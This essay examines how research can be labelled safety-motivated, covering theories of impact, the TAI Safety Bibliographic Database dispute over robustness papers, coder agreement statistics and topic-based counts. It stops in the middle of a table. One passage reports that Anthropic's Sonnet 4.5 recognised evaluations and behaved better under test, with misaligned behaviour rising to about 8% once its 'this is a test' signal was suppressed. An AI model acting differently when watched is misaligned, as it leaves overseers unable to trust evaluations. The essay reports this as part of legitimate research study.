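# Ambiguity in Classifying Machine Learning Research as Safety-Motivated or Not

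## What the "safety-motivated" label is for

Machine learning research is safety-motivated if the researchers did it at least partly because they wanted AI systems to be safe. It can be hard to tell whether a paper qualifies. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the article behind the image software DeepDream, could be classified either way.

*Inceptionism: Going Deeper into Neural Networks*, by Christopher Olah and two colleagues at Google, describes a way to see what an image-classifying network has learned. They started from random noise and adjusted it gradually until the network classified it as, say, a banana, while requiring neighbouring pixels to be related as they are in photographs. The images they made for dumbbells included a weightlifter's arm, perhaps because the training photographs had never shown a dumbbell on its own. They suggested using the technique to understand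 how networks classify, improve their design, check what they have learned, and possibly make art, but they did not mention AI safety. A coder (the person or model that assigns the labels) who considers only the article will therefore mark it as not safety-motivated. A coder who also considers Olah's later career may decide otherwise, because he went on to co-author *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post from his time at OpenAI, sets out his hope that tools of this kind will catch dangerous flaws in advanced AI.

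The label matters because people cite work like this as evidence that research done for other reasons ends up helping safety. They conclude that safety researchers need not explain in advance how their own work will help. If the article was safety-motivated, it does not support this argument.

### Theories of impact and the payoff record

A theory of impact, or theory of change, is an account of the steps by which research will do some good in the world. Effective Thesis' *Theory of Change for High Impact Research*, a guide for students, emphasizes who would have to act differently and how the work could influence them. For example, a project on the inner workings of neural networks might produce a tool that shows when a model is deceiving its users. An AI company would then run the tool before a release, find the fault, and hold the model back. Once a researcher has written the steps down,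 a funder can question each of them. The essay *Nailing the basics* treats a clear theory of change as the minimum a foundation should expect, because it lets the foundation see how convoluted the causal chain is, which steps have evidence behind them, and which assumption the project's success depends on.

Some researchers ask the same of themselves. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside AI models, explained why it now ties its projects to tasks with a measurable result. Each task should also bear on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, turns out well. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a network's internal activity into components a person can interpret. Members improved the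 method's technical scores, but in the first six months they learned little about whether it could make any part of that activity readable. They learned more from concrete tasks, which mostly disproved, for example, their prediction that classifiers built on these components would hold up better on unfamiliar data. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want to judge the whole field similarly, by whether its findings let people make concrete decisions outside interpretability.

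*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) examines the arguments for the field's impact one at a time and rejects most of them, including the hope of auditing models for deception. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI, replied in a comment that this was the wrong way to reason about new science. He wrote that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical use.

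Replies like Ngo's rely on past results that later proved useful. His examples come from the general history of science. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post from 2020, lists examples from AI research, nine by its author's count, all from outside the organisations that work on AGI risk. They include inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers someone's goal from their behaviour, and adversarial training, which safety researchers later used in a scheme for having AI systems debate each other.

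Whether Galileo was motivated by curiosity alone is itself disputed. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, told a workshop of interpretability researchers that Galileo had no practical reason to point a telescope at the sky and was simply curious. A reader of the text objected that Galileo had long been working on the great questions of his time and hoped the sky would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised a paragraph to mention the dispute over whether the Earth moves. On the reader's account, Galileo found roughly the sort of thing he was looking for. The example is still a reason not to demand a practical benefit in advance, but it no longer shows that looking without a goal leads to discoveries.

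### Three claims that lean on the record

People use the payoff record to support three claims, and the evidence that would establish one of them may do nothing for the others:

- (a) Undirected research often pays off for safety.
- (b) A rule requiring a written theory of impact would have blocked useful work.
- (c) Safety-motivated researchers do not choose better topics than other researchers.

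"Often" describes a rate, and a list of successes gives only the numerator. The 2020 post estimates that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI, so nine results over roughly two decades could be a very low yield. The post's author had also named two results from the safety community in 2019 alone and judged both more significant than any of the nine. A commenter pressed the point, guessing that the safety community does about 70% of the work when weighted by value. The author replied that the nine were only the ones that had come to mind, which is fair, but it also means that nobody had made a full count.

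The word "undirected" is also a problem, because research without a safety motive usually has some other aim. In Bau's own story, the telescope came out of the spectacle trade, from a Dutch lens maker who applied for a patent on it. Similarly, according to *Diary of a Doomer*, the wider field took up alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, mainly because its methods were useful for language models, and not much out of curiosity or worry. Successes that came from commercial engineering are weak support for letting people follow their curiosity.

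The claim about blocked work depends on what a funder or supervisor would have turned down. A useful paper with no safety motive does not establish it, since its authors might have given an acceptable safety rationale if asked. Mordvintsev and colleagues nearly gave one when they wrote that visualisation could reveal and help correct training mistakes. *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay on the history of alignment research, observes that people can easily rationalise almost any line of research as having impact. If that is right, the rule would have blocked very little, and funders would also have learned very little from it.

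Requiring researchers to show measured results is stricter than requiring them to explain how their work could help. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises the DeepMind team's approach for this strictness, arguing that only work that beats simpler methods survives, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. However, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows curiosity-driven projects, provided that researchers limit the time they spend and finish by checking their findings against a concrete task.

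Claim (c) compares two groups of people, so testing it requires labelling every paper from both groups, including the failures. Ngo, who argues forcefully for the historical argument, does not fully accept claim (c). In the discussion under his *Defining alignment research*, he grants that researchers who cared about alignment have tended to choose more valuable directions, but he thinks favouring principled, general work directly would capture most of that difference without asking about anyone's motives. He would rather an interpretability team hired someone fascinated by neural networks than someone who cares deeply about good outcomes and finds the networks dull. Another participant preferred the reverse, citing an interpretability researcher who gets unusual leverage by aiming at usefulness, but conceded that this researcher builds on the work of people who did not have that aim.

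### Motive, topic, effect and foresight

Much of the disagreement comes from using one label for four properties of a paper: its authors' motive, its topic, its later effects, and the effects anyone could have foreseen.

Researchers can have a stated motive for their work, which they give in the paper or in public when they do the work, and a private motive, which they leave out. A participant in the discussion with Ngo proposed defining alignment research by its goals, arguing that people usually say what their goals are. Ngo objected that someone could then read all of a researcher's papers and still not know whether they were alignment research.

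The topic, by contrast, is visible in the paper. The 2020 post illustrates how much topic and motive can differ with Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which worked on many of the problems that matter for controlling AGI but did not mention AGI or alignment.

The effect of research is what results from it, and it takes time to appear. Ngo points out that great research often connects fields in ways that nobody sees until the work is well under way. Sometimes the effect on safety is plain. When Anthropic tested its model Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0% because the model had become good at recognising tests. When interpretability researchers there suppressed the model's internal signal for "this is a test", the rate rose to about 8%. In other cases the effect is on something else, such as performance. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits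 Zeiler and Fergus with using an interpretability method in 2013 to find a better image classifier.

Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. *What just happened?* blames that work for speeding up the race to build more capable AI, while Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, has defended it. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* claims more broadly that advances in safety almost always bring powerful AI closer because companies use them to ship products sooner.

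Foresight concerns what a well-informed person could have predicted when the paper came out. An unforeseen payoff is a benefit to AI safety that the researchers neither aimed at nor predicted, and DeepDream is a borderline case. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan 2018) describes how the research behind DeepDream continued after the psychedelic pictures had become a small art movement. Olah later ranked auditing first among the ways such work could help with AGI. Developers would inspect a model before deployment, see what it had learned, and start again if that was wrong. The 2015 DeepDream article already contains this idea, applied to forks and dumbbells. The researchers were thinking of ordinary classification errors and wrote nothing about systems that might behave dangerously, so whether they predicted the payoff depends on how specific a prediction has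 to be.

### Narrow and broad safety

The word "safe" has two senses, so people who agree on the facts about a paper can still label it differently. Narrow safety means preventing catastrophic harm or loss of control from very capable AI. Broad safety means preventing any harm from AI systems, including attacks on them, discrimination, and leaks of personal data. Some writers resist the broad sense. An Anthropic paper on deliberately provoking bad output from language models listed six kinds of harm. *What just happened?* dismisses three of them, including social bias, as ideological and accepts only leaks of personal information as clearly non-partisan.

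How much ordinary research contributes to narrow safety depends heavily on how far the two senses overlap. The 2020 post estimates the safety-relevant share of academic AI research, SR, as

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here C is the share of AI work that aims at capabilities, CS is the part of that work that overlaps with short-term safety (the safety of existing systems), S is the share of AI work on short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety that carries over to the long-term problem of controlling AGI. SL appears in both terms, so the formula reduces to SL × (C × CS + S) and the estimate is proportional to SL. As an invented example, suppose there are 90,000 researchers and the expression in brackets equals 10%. The formula then gives 900 researchers effectively working on narrow safety if a tenth of short-term safety carries over, and 90 if a hundredth does. The post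 counts this work as 80% less effective than work aimed directly at AGI, which reduces these figures to the equivalent of 180 and 18 people. The commenter who gave the 70% figure thought even this discount was too small.

Four research areas supply many of the papers that are hard to label.

*Interpretability* tries to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. Training sets the network's millions or billions of numerical parameters automatically, so even its developers cannot directly read the rules it follows. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has compared the goal to an MRI scan of a model.

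*Adversarial examples* are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets them wrong. A few small changes to the pixels of a photograph can make a classifier assign it to a different category. Researchers study them as a security weakness, a clue to what networks learn, and a warning about how AI systems fail in difficult conditions.

*Algorithmic fairness* deals with automated decisions, such as those on loans, hiring or bail, that treat some groups worse than others. Researchers define measures of unequal treatment, such as the difference in error rates between groups, and design methods to reduce it. This work is broad safety by definition, though the 2020 post also describes parts of it as relevant to controlling AGI.

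*Privacy-preserving learning* means training models on personal data without exposing the people the data describe. An ordinary model may memorise a phone number from its training text and later reproduce it. One common defence, differential privacy, adds random noise during training so that the finished model would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. A leaked phone number is a harm in the broad sense but not, by itself, in the narrow one.

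## Judging motive paper by paper

Before reading any papers, a coder who labels them by motive has to decide what to label, at what date to judge the motive, which evidence to accept, and how much of a safety motive is enough. These four decisions make up the coding rule. The choice of evidence alone could change the label for *Inceptionism*, and the other three decisions can matter just as much.

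### Unit, date, evidence and rule

A label for safety motivation can apply to a paper, an author or a line of work. Labelling papers is the obvious choice because the payoff record lists individual results, but a paper may contain almost nothing about why its authors wrote it. Authors leave more evidence, including talks, posts and job changes, but a single label per author also covers work done for other reasons, such as finishing a doctorate. Many researchers contribute to a line of work, and those who started it may have had different motives from those who joined later.

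Motives change, so the coder also has to decide which point in time to judge. The natural choice is when the researchers chose the project, which may be years before publication. A researcher who moved into safety in 2020 and now describes a 2015 paper as a step in that direction may be right, or may be reading a later interest into an earlier project.

Evidence of motive can come from a paper's text, its authors' affiliations and acknowledgements, and what they say later. The text gives the stated motive, but it can omit a private one or overstate concern for safety, since a sentence about safety is easy to add and may please a funder. Affiliations and acknowledgements show who employed and funded the authors, though people take jobs and grants for many reasons. Later statements can reveal private motives directly, but they come mostly from researchers prominent enough for someone to ask.

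The last decision is how strong the motive must be. Suppose a doctoral student works on robustness, meaning how well a model copes with unusual or hostile inputs, mainly because the topic is popular and partly because she worries about advanced AI. A coder will label her paper safety-motivated if any safety motive is enough, but not if safety must be the main motive. Under the counterfactual test, the coder asks whether the paper would exist if nobody had worried about advanced AI. The answer depends on details that have little to do with how much she worried. If she almost chose another topic, a slight worry was enough to change her choice. If ten other groups were about to publish the same result, even a strong worry made no difference to whether it appeared.

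### The TAI Safety Bibliographic Database

Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel faced these decisions when they compiled the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which they released in December 2020. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that could change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Riedel and Deibel wanted to help donors assess the organisations working on TAI safety, and to give others a bibliography to build on. The core of the database, which they aimed to make nearly complete, is about 360 papers, books and reports from 2016 to 2020. All are connected with one of 17 organisations that focus at least partly on TAI safety, including DeepMind, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). They collected about 570 other items less systematically, including blog posts, older work and papers from other institutions.

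A paper qualified if concern for good outcomes from TAI directly motivated its contents and it added something substantive on the subject. It did not have to mention TAI. The curators also applied a counterfactual test, leaving out a paper if it would probably have appeared even without anyone's concern about TAI safety. They generally excluded articles on self-driving car safety and included articles on the foundations of decision theory for AGI.

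Some researchers work in places where talk of TAI would seem strange, and the curators did not want to penalise them for leaving it out. But accepting everything relevant to safety would have brought in far too many papers, including the whole literature on adversarial examples, which they thought people wrote to advance capabilities and near-term safety. Judging motive let them include some papers that did not mention TAI without including them all. The curators also wanted to support researchers motivated by TAI safety and help them find each other's work. They conceded that judgements of motive are inherently subjective.

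The rule suits a donor, who wants to know what an organisation's existence added. Someone testing whether undirected research produces useful results would instead need to know what the researchers were trying to achieve, even if others would have done the same work without them.

Much of the evidence came through organisations. The curators credited a paper to an organisation if the authors listed it as an affiliation or acknowledged its funding. They also emailed organisations to ask for missing papers, and almost all replied. They had to search review articles and other literature for papers with no such connection. This affected even simple counts. Technical safety papers from the 17 organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, while the count for all institutions fell only from 92 to 82. The curators could not explain the drop and warned against drawing strong conclusions from any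 of their data.

By convention, preprints were dated by their first appearance and published articles by their publication, so *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decision theory paper by Levinstein and Soares, counts as 2020 although a version had been available since at least 2017. A coder who judged its motive as of 2020 would be judging it at least three years after that version appeared.

Riedel and Deibel had more than 1,500 papers to classify and expected to make mistakes. According to a reply under their post on the forum LessWrong, the laborious part was dealing with authors and classifying papers, because software could fetch the bibliographic details in a click or two. Riedel and Deibel kept imported papers that failed the criteria under the tag "NotSafety". They tagged papers that looked borderline on a first pass "AmbiguousSafety" so they could easily reconsider them. They also invited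 safety researchers to take a batch of papers and recommend labels.

The ambiguous tag lets anyone who reuses the labels compare results with and without the borderline papers. This comparison matters because, as the curators noted, borderline papers often have wider audiences and can dominate a ranking by citations.

### The dispute over robustness papers

In a comment on 22 December 2020, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt questioned several of the labels. Riedel's reply addressed him only as Jacob, but he posted as "jsteinhardt" and linked to his own 2019 review of alignment research, which the database post lists under Steinhardt's name.

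Steinhardt began with two papers whose first author was Dan Hendrycks. The database included AugMix, a way of training image classifiers on mixtures of altered pictures so they handle unfamiliar ones better. It left out a paper on common corruptions, which tests classifiers on pictures degraded by, for example, noise or blur. By his account, the two papers came out in the same year, and the missing one had four times the citations, enough to put it well ahead of everything else on the 2019 list. The main difference he could see was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. He worried that this kind of bias hurt junior doctoral students most.

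He also asked for the database to include two papers from Zico Kolter's research group on verification, which means proving that a classifier's answer will not change when someone alters the input slightly. Eric Wong and Kolter enclosed all the outputs a network could produce in a simpler geometric shape and checked the whole shape. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. This gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. The database already contained a verification paper by Aditi Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Percy Liang, and he could not see why it was included when the other two were not. He described himself as obviously biased about Raghunathan and Hendrycks.

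Riedel answered that the database favoured safety organisations, not large ones, since small organisations were more likely to reply to emails. The curators had no easy way to track safety researchers outside these organisations, which Riedel admitted was unfair. Still, Riedel leaned towards excluding Hendrycks's papers, because they would probably have appeared even if nobody had done research for the sake of TAI safety. Riedel added the papers by Hendrycks, Wong and Cohen for the time being, but guessed that they would drop out at the next year's review because their motivation was too near-term. The same paper could change label within a year with no new evidence about its authors.

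Steinhardt's reply was partly about consistency. The database had a fairly comprehensive list of DeepMind's work on adversarial robustness. He argued that if Wong's and Cohen's papers were excluded, about half of the DeepMind papers should be too, because they dealt with almost identical topics and in some cases followed up Wong's work. He also thought that judging motive could favour certain organisations, because coders end up relying on branding. When a paper does not mention TAI, a coder looks for other signs, and an employer's reputation for safety is easy to spot. Two similar papers can then get different labels because of where their authors work.

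He also objected to the counterfactual test. He agreed that similar papers would probably have come out within three years, but found it unreasonable to require that nobody else would have done the work. He thought most of the included papers from CHAI and DeepMind would fail that requirement too. He accepted that a paper someone else was about to write deserves less excitement, but thought this had little to do with motivation.

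His three years show that the test does not specify how similar the replacement must be or how soon it must appear. If any comparable paper within a few years counts, very little research in a busy field will pass. If only the same paper by the same people counts, almost anything by a researcher who chose the topic out of worry about advanced AI will pass.

Riedel accepted much of this, agreeing that a focus on motivation can contribute to organisational bias and saying that most of the DeepMind papers in question should be dropped too. Dropping them would treat DeepMind and Kolter's group alike, but it would not show that the researchers in either place lacked a safety motive.

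Steinhardt then imagined a small group at MIRI working on verification and getting little attention from academics. He expected its papers to meet the database's criteria reliably. In fact, many academics worked on verification, which he credited to early papers by Wong and Kolter and by Raghunathan and colleagues that had shown promising ways forward. This seemed strictly better to him than the MIRI case, yet the success made the work look like ordinary academic research. Riedel replied that the MIRI researchers would probably explain the connection to TAI, which would make it easier to see or mislead a non-expert into seeing more of a connection than there was. Faced with such inconsistencies, Riedel would lean heavily towards excluding all the papers concerned, including the imaginary ones from MIRI.

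Steinhardt's example is a serious problem for applying the counterfactual test to old papers. Whether others would have written a paper depends on how many people were in the field, and a successful paper attracts people to the field. A coder who looks back from a crowded field will tend to underestimate how much the first papers depended on their authors' particular concerns.

He proposed including at least the early work that opened up a productive line of research relevant to TAI, such as the initial papers on adversarial examples. Riedel thought an ideal database would do this, but had no way to judge which papers were notable. A simple citation count would not work, because the citations would have to come from TAI safety papers. The proposal is sensible for a reading list but would be circular for the payoff record, because a paper would earn the safety label by proving useful to safety,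 and hardly any payoffs could still count as unforeseen.

### Three meanings of "motivated"

Riedel explained that "motivation" was meant in a technical sense. It referred to what made a topic worth picking out from all possible topics, and so to whether the topic was "unusually likely to lead to TAI safety results down the line", not to the author's altruism. Riedel wanted criteria that did not require judging a paper's quality. They had to include everything explicitly about TAI safety but not everything merely relevant to it, without penalizing papers for not mentioning TAI. A paper that did not mention TAI would therefore qualify if safety researchers were unusually likely to want to read it and safety donors would want to fund it. Riedel acknowledged that this might still be too vague.

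The word now had three meanings. When the curators wrote that they wanted to support researchers motivated by TAI safety, they meant the researchers' own reasons. The counterfactual test concerns what would have happened in a world without the worry. Riedel's explanation to Steinhardt concerns the prospects of the topic. The meanings often agree, but three invented papers show how they can come apart:

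| Invented paper | Did the authors care about TAI safety? | Did it depend on someone's concern about TAI? | Was the topic unusually promising for TAI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worried student slightly improves a standard result in a crowded field | Yes | No | No |
| A mathematician with no interest in AI risk takes a safety charity's grant to study decision theory for AGI | No | Yes | Yes |
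| A shop's engineers stop its recommendation system from exploiting flaws in its goal, in order to raise sales | No | No | Yes |

If all three papers later proved useful for safety, the mathematician's and the engineers' papers would enter the payoff record as research without a safety motive under the first column. Under the second, the student's and the engineers' papers would enter it, although the student cared about safety. Under the third, only the student's paper would, because the other two topics already looked promising.

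The claim that safety-motivated researchers choose no better topics than others is about people, so it has to be tested with the first column. If a coder used Riedel's topic sense, "safety-motivated" would already mean that the topic was good, which would settle part of the question in advance. The claim that a rule requiring a theory of impact would have blocked useful work is closer to the third column, because a funder would have judged the topic's prospects regardless of the applicant's private motives.

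### Measuring agreement between coders

If two people apply the same rule to the same papers and often disagree, the rule leaves too much to the coder. The simplest measure is the percentage of papers on which they agree, but this can look high even when the coders disagree about most of the difficult papers. Suppose that two coders label 100 papers:

| | Coder B: safety | Coder B: not safety | Total |
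|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: safety | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Coder A: not safety | 7 | 75 | 82 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 85 of the 100 papers, but neither coder labelled 75 of those as safety research. Of the 25 papers that at least one coder labelled as safety research, they agree on only 10.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

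Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if each coder handed out the same number of labels at random. Coder A uses "safety" for 18% of the papers and B for 17%, so by chance both would choose it 0.18 × 0.17 = 3.1% of the time. Both would choose "not safety" 0.82 × 0.83 = 68.1% of the time. Adding these gives p_e ≈ 0.711, and

κ = (0.85 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coders are about halfway between the two. If each had labelled about half the papers safety, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.70. A coder who marked every paper "not safety" would agree with A on 82 papers but get a kappa of 0.

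Safety papers are a small part of machine learning, so a coder working through the whole field will see mostly easy negatives. For example, the published dataset *tai safety research* includes a paper by Yarats and colleagues on making reinforcement learning more stable in simulated control tasks. Its label is "not TAI safety research", and few coders would disagree, although the abstract mentions robustness to noise. Cases like this raise the percentage of agreement but don't show how the rule handles Cohen or Hendrycks.

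Kappa also cannot reveal a mistake that both coders make. If both treat DeepMind's name as a sign of safety motivation, they will agree closely, and their labels will have the bias that Steinhardt described.

Riedel and Deibel did not publish a kappa, but outsiders have tried to reproduce their labels. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), a set of 11 classification tasks for testing language models, used the database's labels for one task, and Riedel was a co-author. Crowd workers received written instructions and 50 labelled examples. Five workers labelled each of 100 items, and their most common answer was used. The workers scored 0.609 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed papers and false alarms, averaged here over the two labels. GPT-3 scored 0.656, and even the older and much smaller GPT-2 scored 0.612. Always choosing the more common label would have scored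 0.344.

The crowd workers had therefore learned something from the rule and examples, but much less than they needed. Alex and colleagues attribute this to the expertise in AI safety that the task requires. But Riedel had told Steinhardt that neither curator had technical expertise in the field. Some of the gap may instead come from judgements the curators made that the instructions did not capture. The test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

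For *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a survey of software engineering research, two people independently coded the same 100 candidate papers. They agreed 86.4% of the time on a paper's general stance, with three options, and 65.9% of the time on its problem area, with 22. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were much closer, at 0.680 and 0.624, because two people choosing among 22 options seldom agree by chance. A language model then applied the same rules to the whole collection, and its labels agreed with the human ones at a kappa of 0.72. All the evidence came from titles and abstracts, where a private motive is very unlikely to appear.

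Models make it affordable to label thousands of papers but do not remove the ambiguity. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a replication in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original human coders at about 0.44, while those coders had agreed with one another at 0.45. The models did about as well as another human coder would, but people often disagreed on this task.

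### A published codebook

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examines which values machine learning papers promote. The researchers did not code for safety motives, but one of their questions, how authors justify their choice of project, comes close to motive. They published all their annotations and their codebook, which sets out the categories and how to apply them so that other people can check or repeat the coding.

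"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" analyzes 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and recorded which values each sentence presented as desirable, such as novelty or efficiency. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, then worked through ten randomly chosen papers together until they fully agreed, adding values as they found them. They then annotated the whole set, adding more values by consensus and merging those that overlapped, and ended with 59. They also rated each paper on two four-step scales, one for how well it connected the project to a need of society and one for how far it discussed possible harm.

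On the first scale, 68% of the papers mentioned no societal need and another 17% mentioned one without explaining the connection. Only 11% justified the connection to some extent and 4% rigorously. 98% of the papers mentioned no harms. If most influential papers give no social reason for their work, not mentioning safety is weak evidence that a paper's authors had no safety motive.

Birhane and colleagues also point out that researchers write conference papers to persuade reviewers, and so reveal which values they think the community holds. This suited their study of the community. It is harder for a coder to tell from a paper why particular people did the work, because authors who expect reviewers to dislike talk of advanced AI will leave it out.

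The published scores cover some of the research that Steinhardt and Riedel argued about. Cohen's paper on randomized smoothing and a paper by Hendrycks and colleagues on pre-training (not one of the two in the dispute) have the lowest score for justification because they mention no societal need. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, also a 2019 paper on adversarial robustness, scores one step higher, and *Adversarial Training for Free!* scores two steps higher. The differences reflect how the authors presented their work, and a text-only rule for safety motives would be just as sensitive to the wording of an introduction.

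To check reliability, pairs of annotators independently coded 40% of the papers. They agreed on values 87.0% of the time, but kappa was only 0.45, using a version for items that can have several labels. Each sentence had 75 possible values at that stage and most did not apply, so the coders had many easy chances to agree, as in the 100-paper example. On the rating scales, where a near miss counts as partial agreement, kappa was 0.60 for societal need and 0.79 for harm. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane's thesis on the wider subject, reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.61 for values in the same study, noticeably higher than the paper's 0.45, which shows why a kappa is hard to interpret without its exact method.

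They also tried to automate the work by training simple classifiers only on which words appeared in each sentence. For most values, the classifiers had F1 scores of around 0.5 or less, and they did well mainly where a few words such as "accuracy" identified the value. Language models have improved a great deal since, but later schemes still tend to rely on short texts. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) leaves introductions and full papers to future work.

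Birhane's team agreed much more closely about the collection as a whole than about single papers. All the annotators found the same values in it, and they largely agreed on the order from most to least common. Annotators can disagree about many individual papers and still produce similar totals, because some of their differences cancel out. That is reassuring for anyone estimating what share of machine learning research is safety-motivated, but less so for the payoff record, which is a short list of particular papers where one disputed label can remove a leading example.

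## Labelling by topic, employer or funder

Most people who count safety papers label papers by topic, or by who employed or funded the authors, rather than by motive. A coder can usually find this information in the paper itself, which makes it possible to label tens of thousands of papers, whereas Riedel and Deibel struggled with about 1,500. But someone still has to define safety to label by topic, or choose a list of organisations to label by employer.

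### The Emerging Technology Observatory's definition

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), publishes statistics on research topics. It had to write its own definition of AI safety research, which is research that focuses on ensuring that AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions".

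"Focuses" means that safety has to be the main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated paper is not enough. Developers often do not state their intentions, so ETO's staff assume that they do not intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. A credit-scoring system that illegally discriminates by race is therefore not working as intended, and research on preventing such discrimination counts as safety research. Side effects have to follow directly from what a system does, so an article on how widespread AI might destabilise governments does not count.

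The definition is close to broad safety, but it leaves out some work that belongs to narrow safety. Research agendas usually don't count, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which lists open problems, would probably be excluded, although few people would doubt that it was motivated by safety.

ETO built a classifier, described in its *Documentation*, to apply the definition to a whole literature. Staff labelled 2,806 articles from their titles and abstracts. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of these and agreed with the staff labels 75% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because ETO does not report how many of the 256 were safety papers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.5 if both coders had labelled half of the papers as safety, but about 0.22 if both had labelled a fifth that way.

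ETO's team then used weak supervision, which trains a model on many rough labels instead of a few careful ones. They wrote 83 labelling functions, simple rules that each give a rough label for whether an article is about safety. Of these, 69 look for certain words, patterns or dates, and 14 check whether an article belongs to a group of similarly worded articles. The team kept only rules with a precision of at least 74%, meaning that at least 74% of the articles a rule picked out were labelled correctly. They combined the rules' outputs into provisional labels, including for articles nobody had read, and trained the final model on those. They then used the model to label every English-language AI article in ETO's collection.

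When the team checked the model against staff labels, staff agreed with 73.1% of its safety labels, and it found 79.8% of the articles staff had labelled as safety. These rates may not hold for AI research as a whole. ETO's published scores imply that nearly a third of the test articles were safety papers and that the model wrongly flagged about 13% of the rest. At that error rate, it would label more than 13% of all AI research as safety. It labels about 2%, so the test articles must have been harder than usual, and nobody knows how many of its labels are wrong across the full collection.

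The 2% comes from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. ETO has since published figures for 2019 to 2024 that don't include a new total but allow a rough estimate. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts research on AI in medicine at nearly 200,000 articles, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. The safety share is then just under 3%.

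ETO also reports that safety research grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023. However, some of the labelling functions used publication dates, so an article's year may have affected its label, which could have exaggerated the growth. ETO describes its numbers as estimates and its definition as deliberately broad.

### Citation clusters and a list compiled by Claude

Aiken, Dunham and colleagues point out in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (2024) that keyword searches become outdated as vocabulary changes. Researchers can avoid some of this problem by grouping papers that cite one another, although the groups do not always match a topic.

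Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used groups of this kind from CSET's map of the scientific literature. They looked for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be instead of receiving a fixed one. They began with 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers used their keywords and at least half were about AI, then read titles to narrow these to 13. Finally, they sampled papers from each cluster and dropped any in which less than 40% of the sample seemed relevant. This left eight clusters with 15,197 papers. The largest had 4,406 papers, almost entirely on adversarial examples.

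Toner and Acharya's exclusion of a cluster on disentanglement shows how motive can affect labelling even under a topic rule. Disentanglement research aims to train models that map onto the real world more clearly. Toner and Acharya noted that it helps interpretability but that researchers often pursue it for other reasons. Riedel and Deibel had much the same opinion of adversarial examples, but Toner and Acharya kept those papers.

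Toner and Acharya called their analysis exploratory. Their clusters include some irrelevant papers and miss some relevant ones, and a later update to the map replaced all eight with similar but not identical clusters. The starting vocabulary also affects which clusters a search finds. ETO's *Who cares about trust* describes a search by Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco, who took keywords for trustworthy AI from a US government risk framework and found 18 clusters.

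A 2026 project, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, also relied on citations but used a language model to decide which papers were about safety. Its compiler started with about 350 safety papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it was confident were about safety. The database now holds nearly 4,000 papers. Because the search started from those 350 papers, the database favours work that cites the same literature. It would probably miss a safety-motivated researcher who publishes among statisticians and cites their work.

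### The 2026 conference tracker

Another recent count avoids this problem by starting from a complete list. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences, from 2019 onwards. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning risks from the most advanced systems and from misalignment
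- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the first class. It also assigned each of these papers to one of 17 subdomains and scored how central safety was to the paper. Interpretability is the largest subdomain, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457.

| Year | Labelled safety | Safety share | All accepted papers |
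|---|---|---|---|
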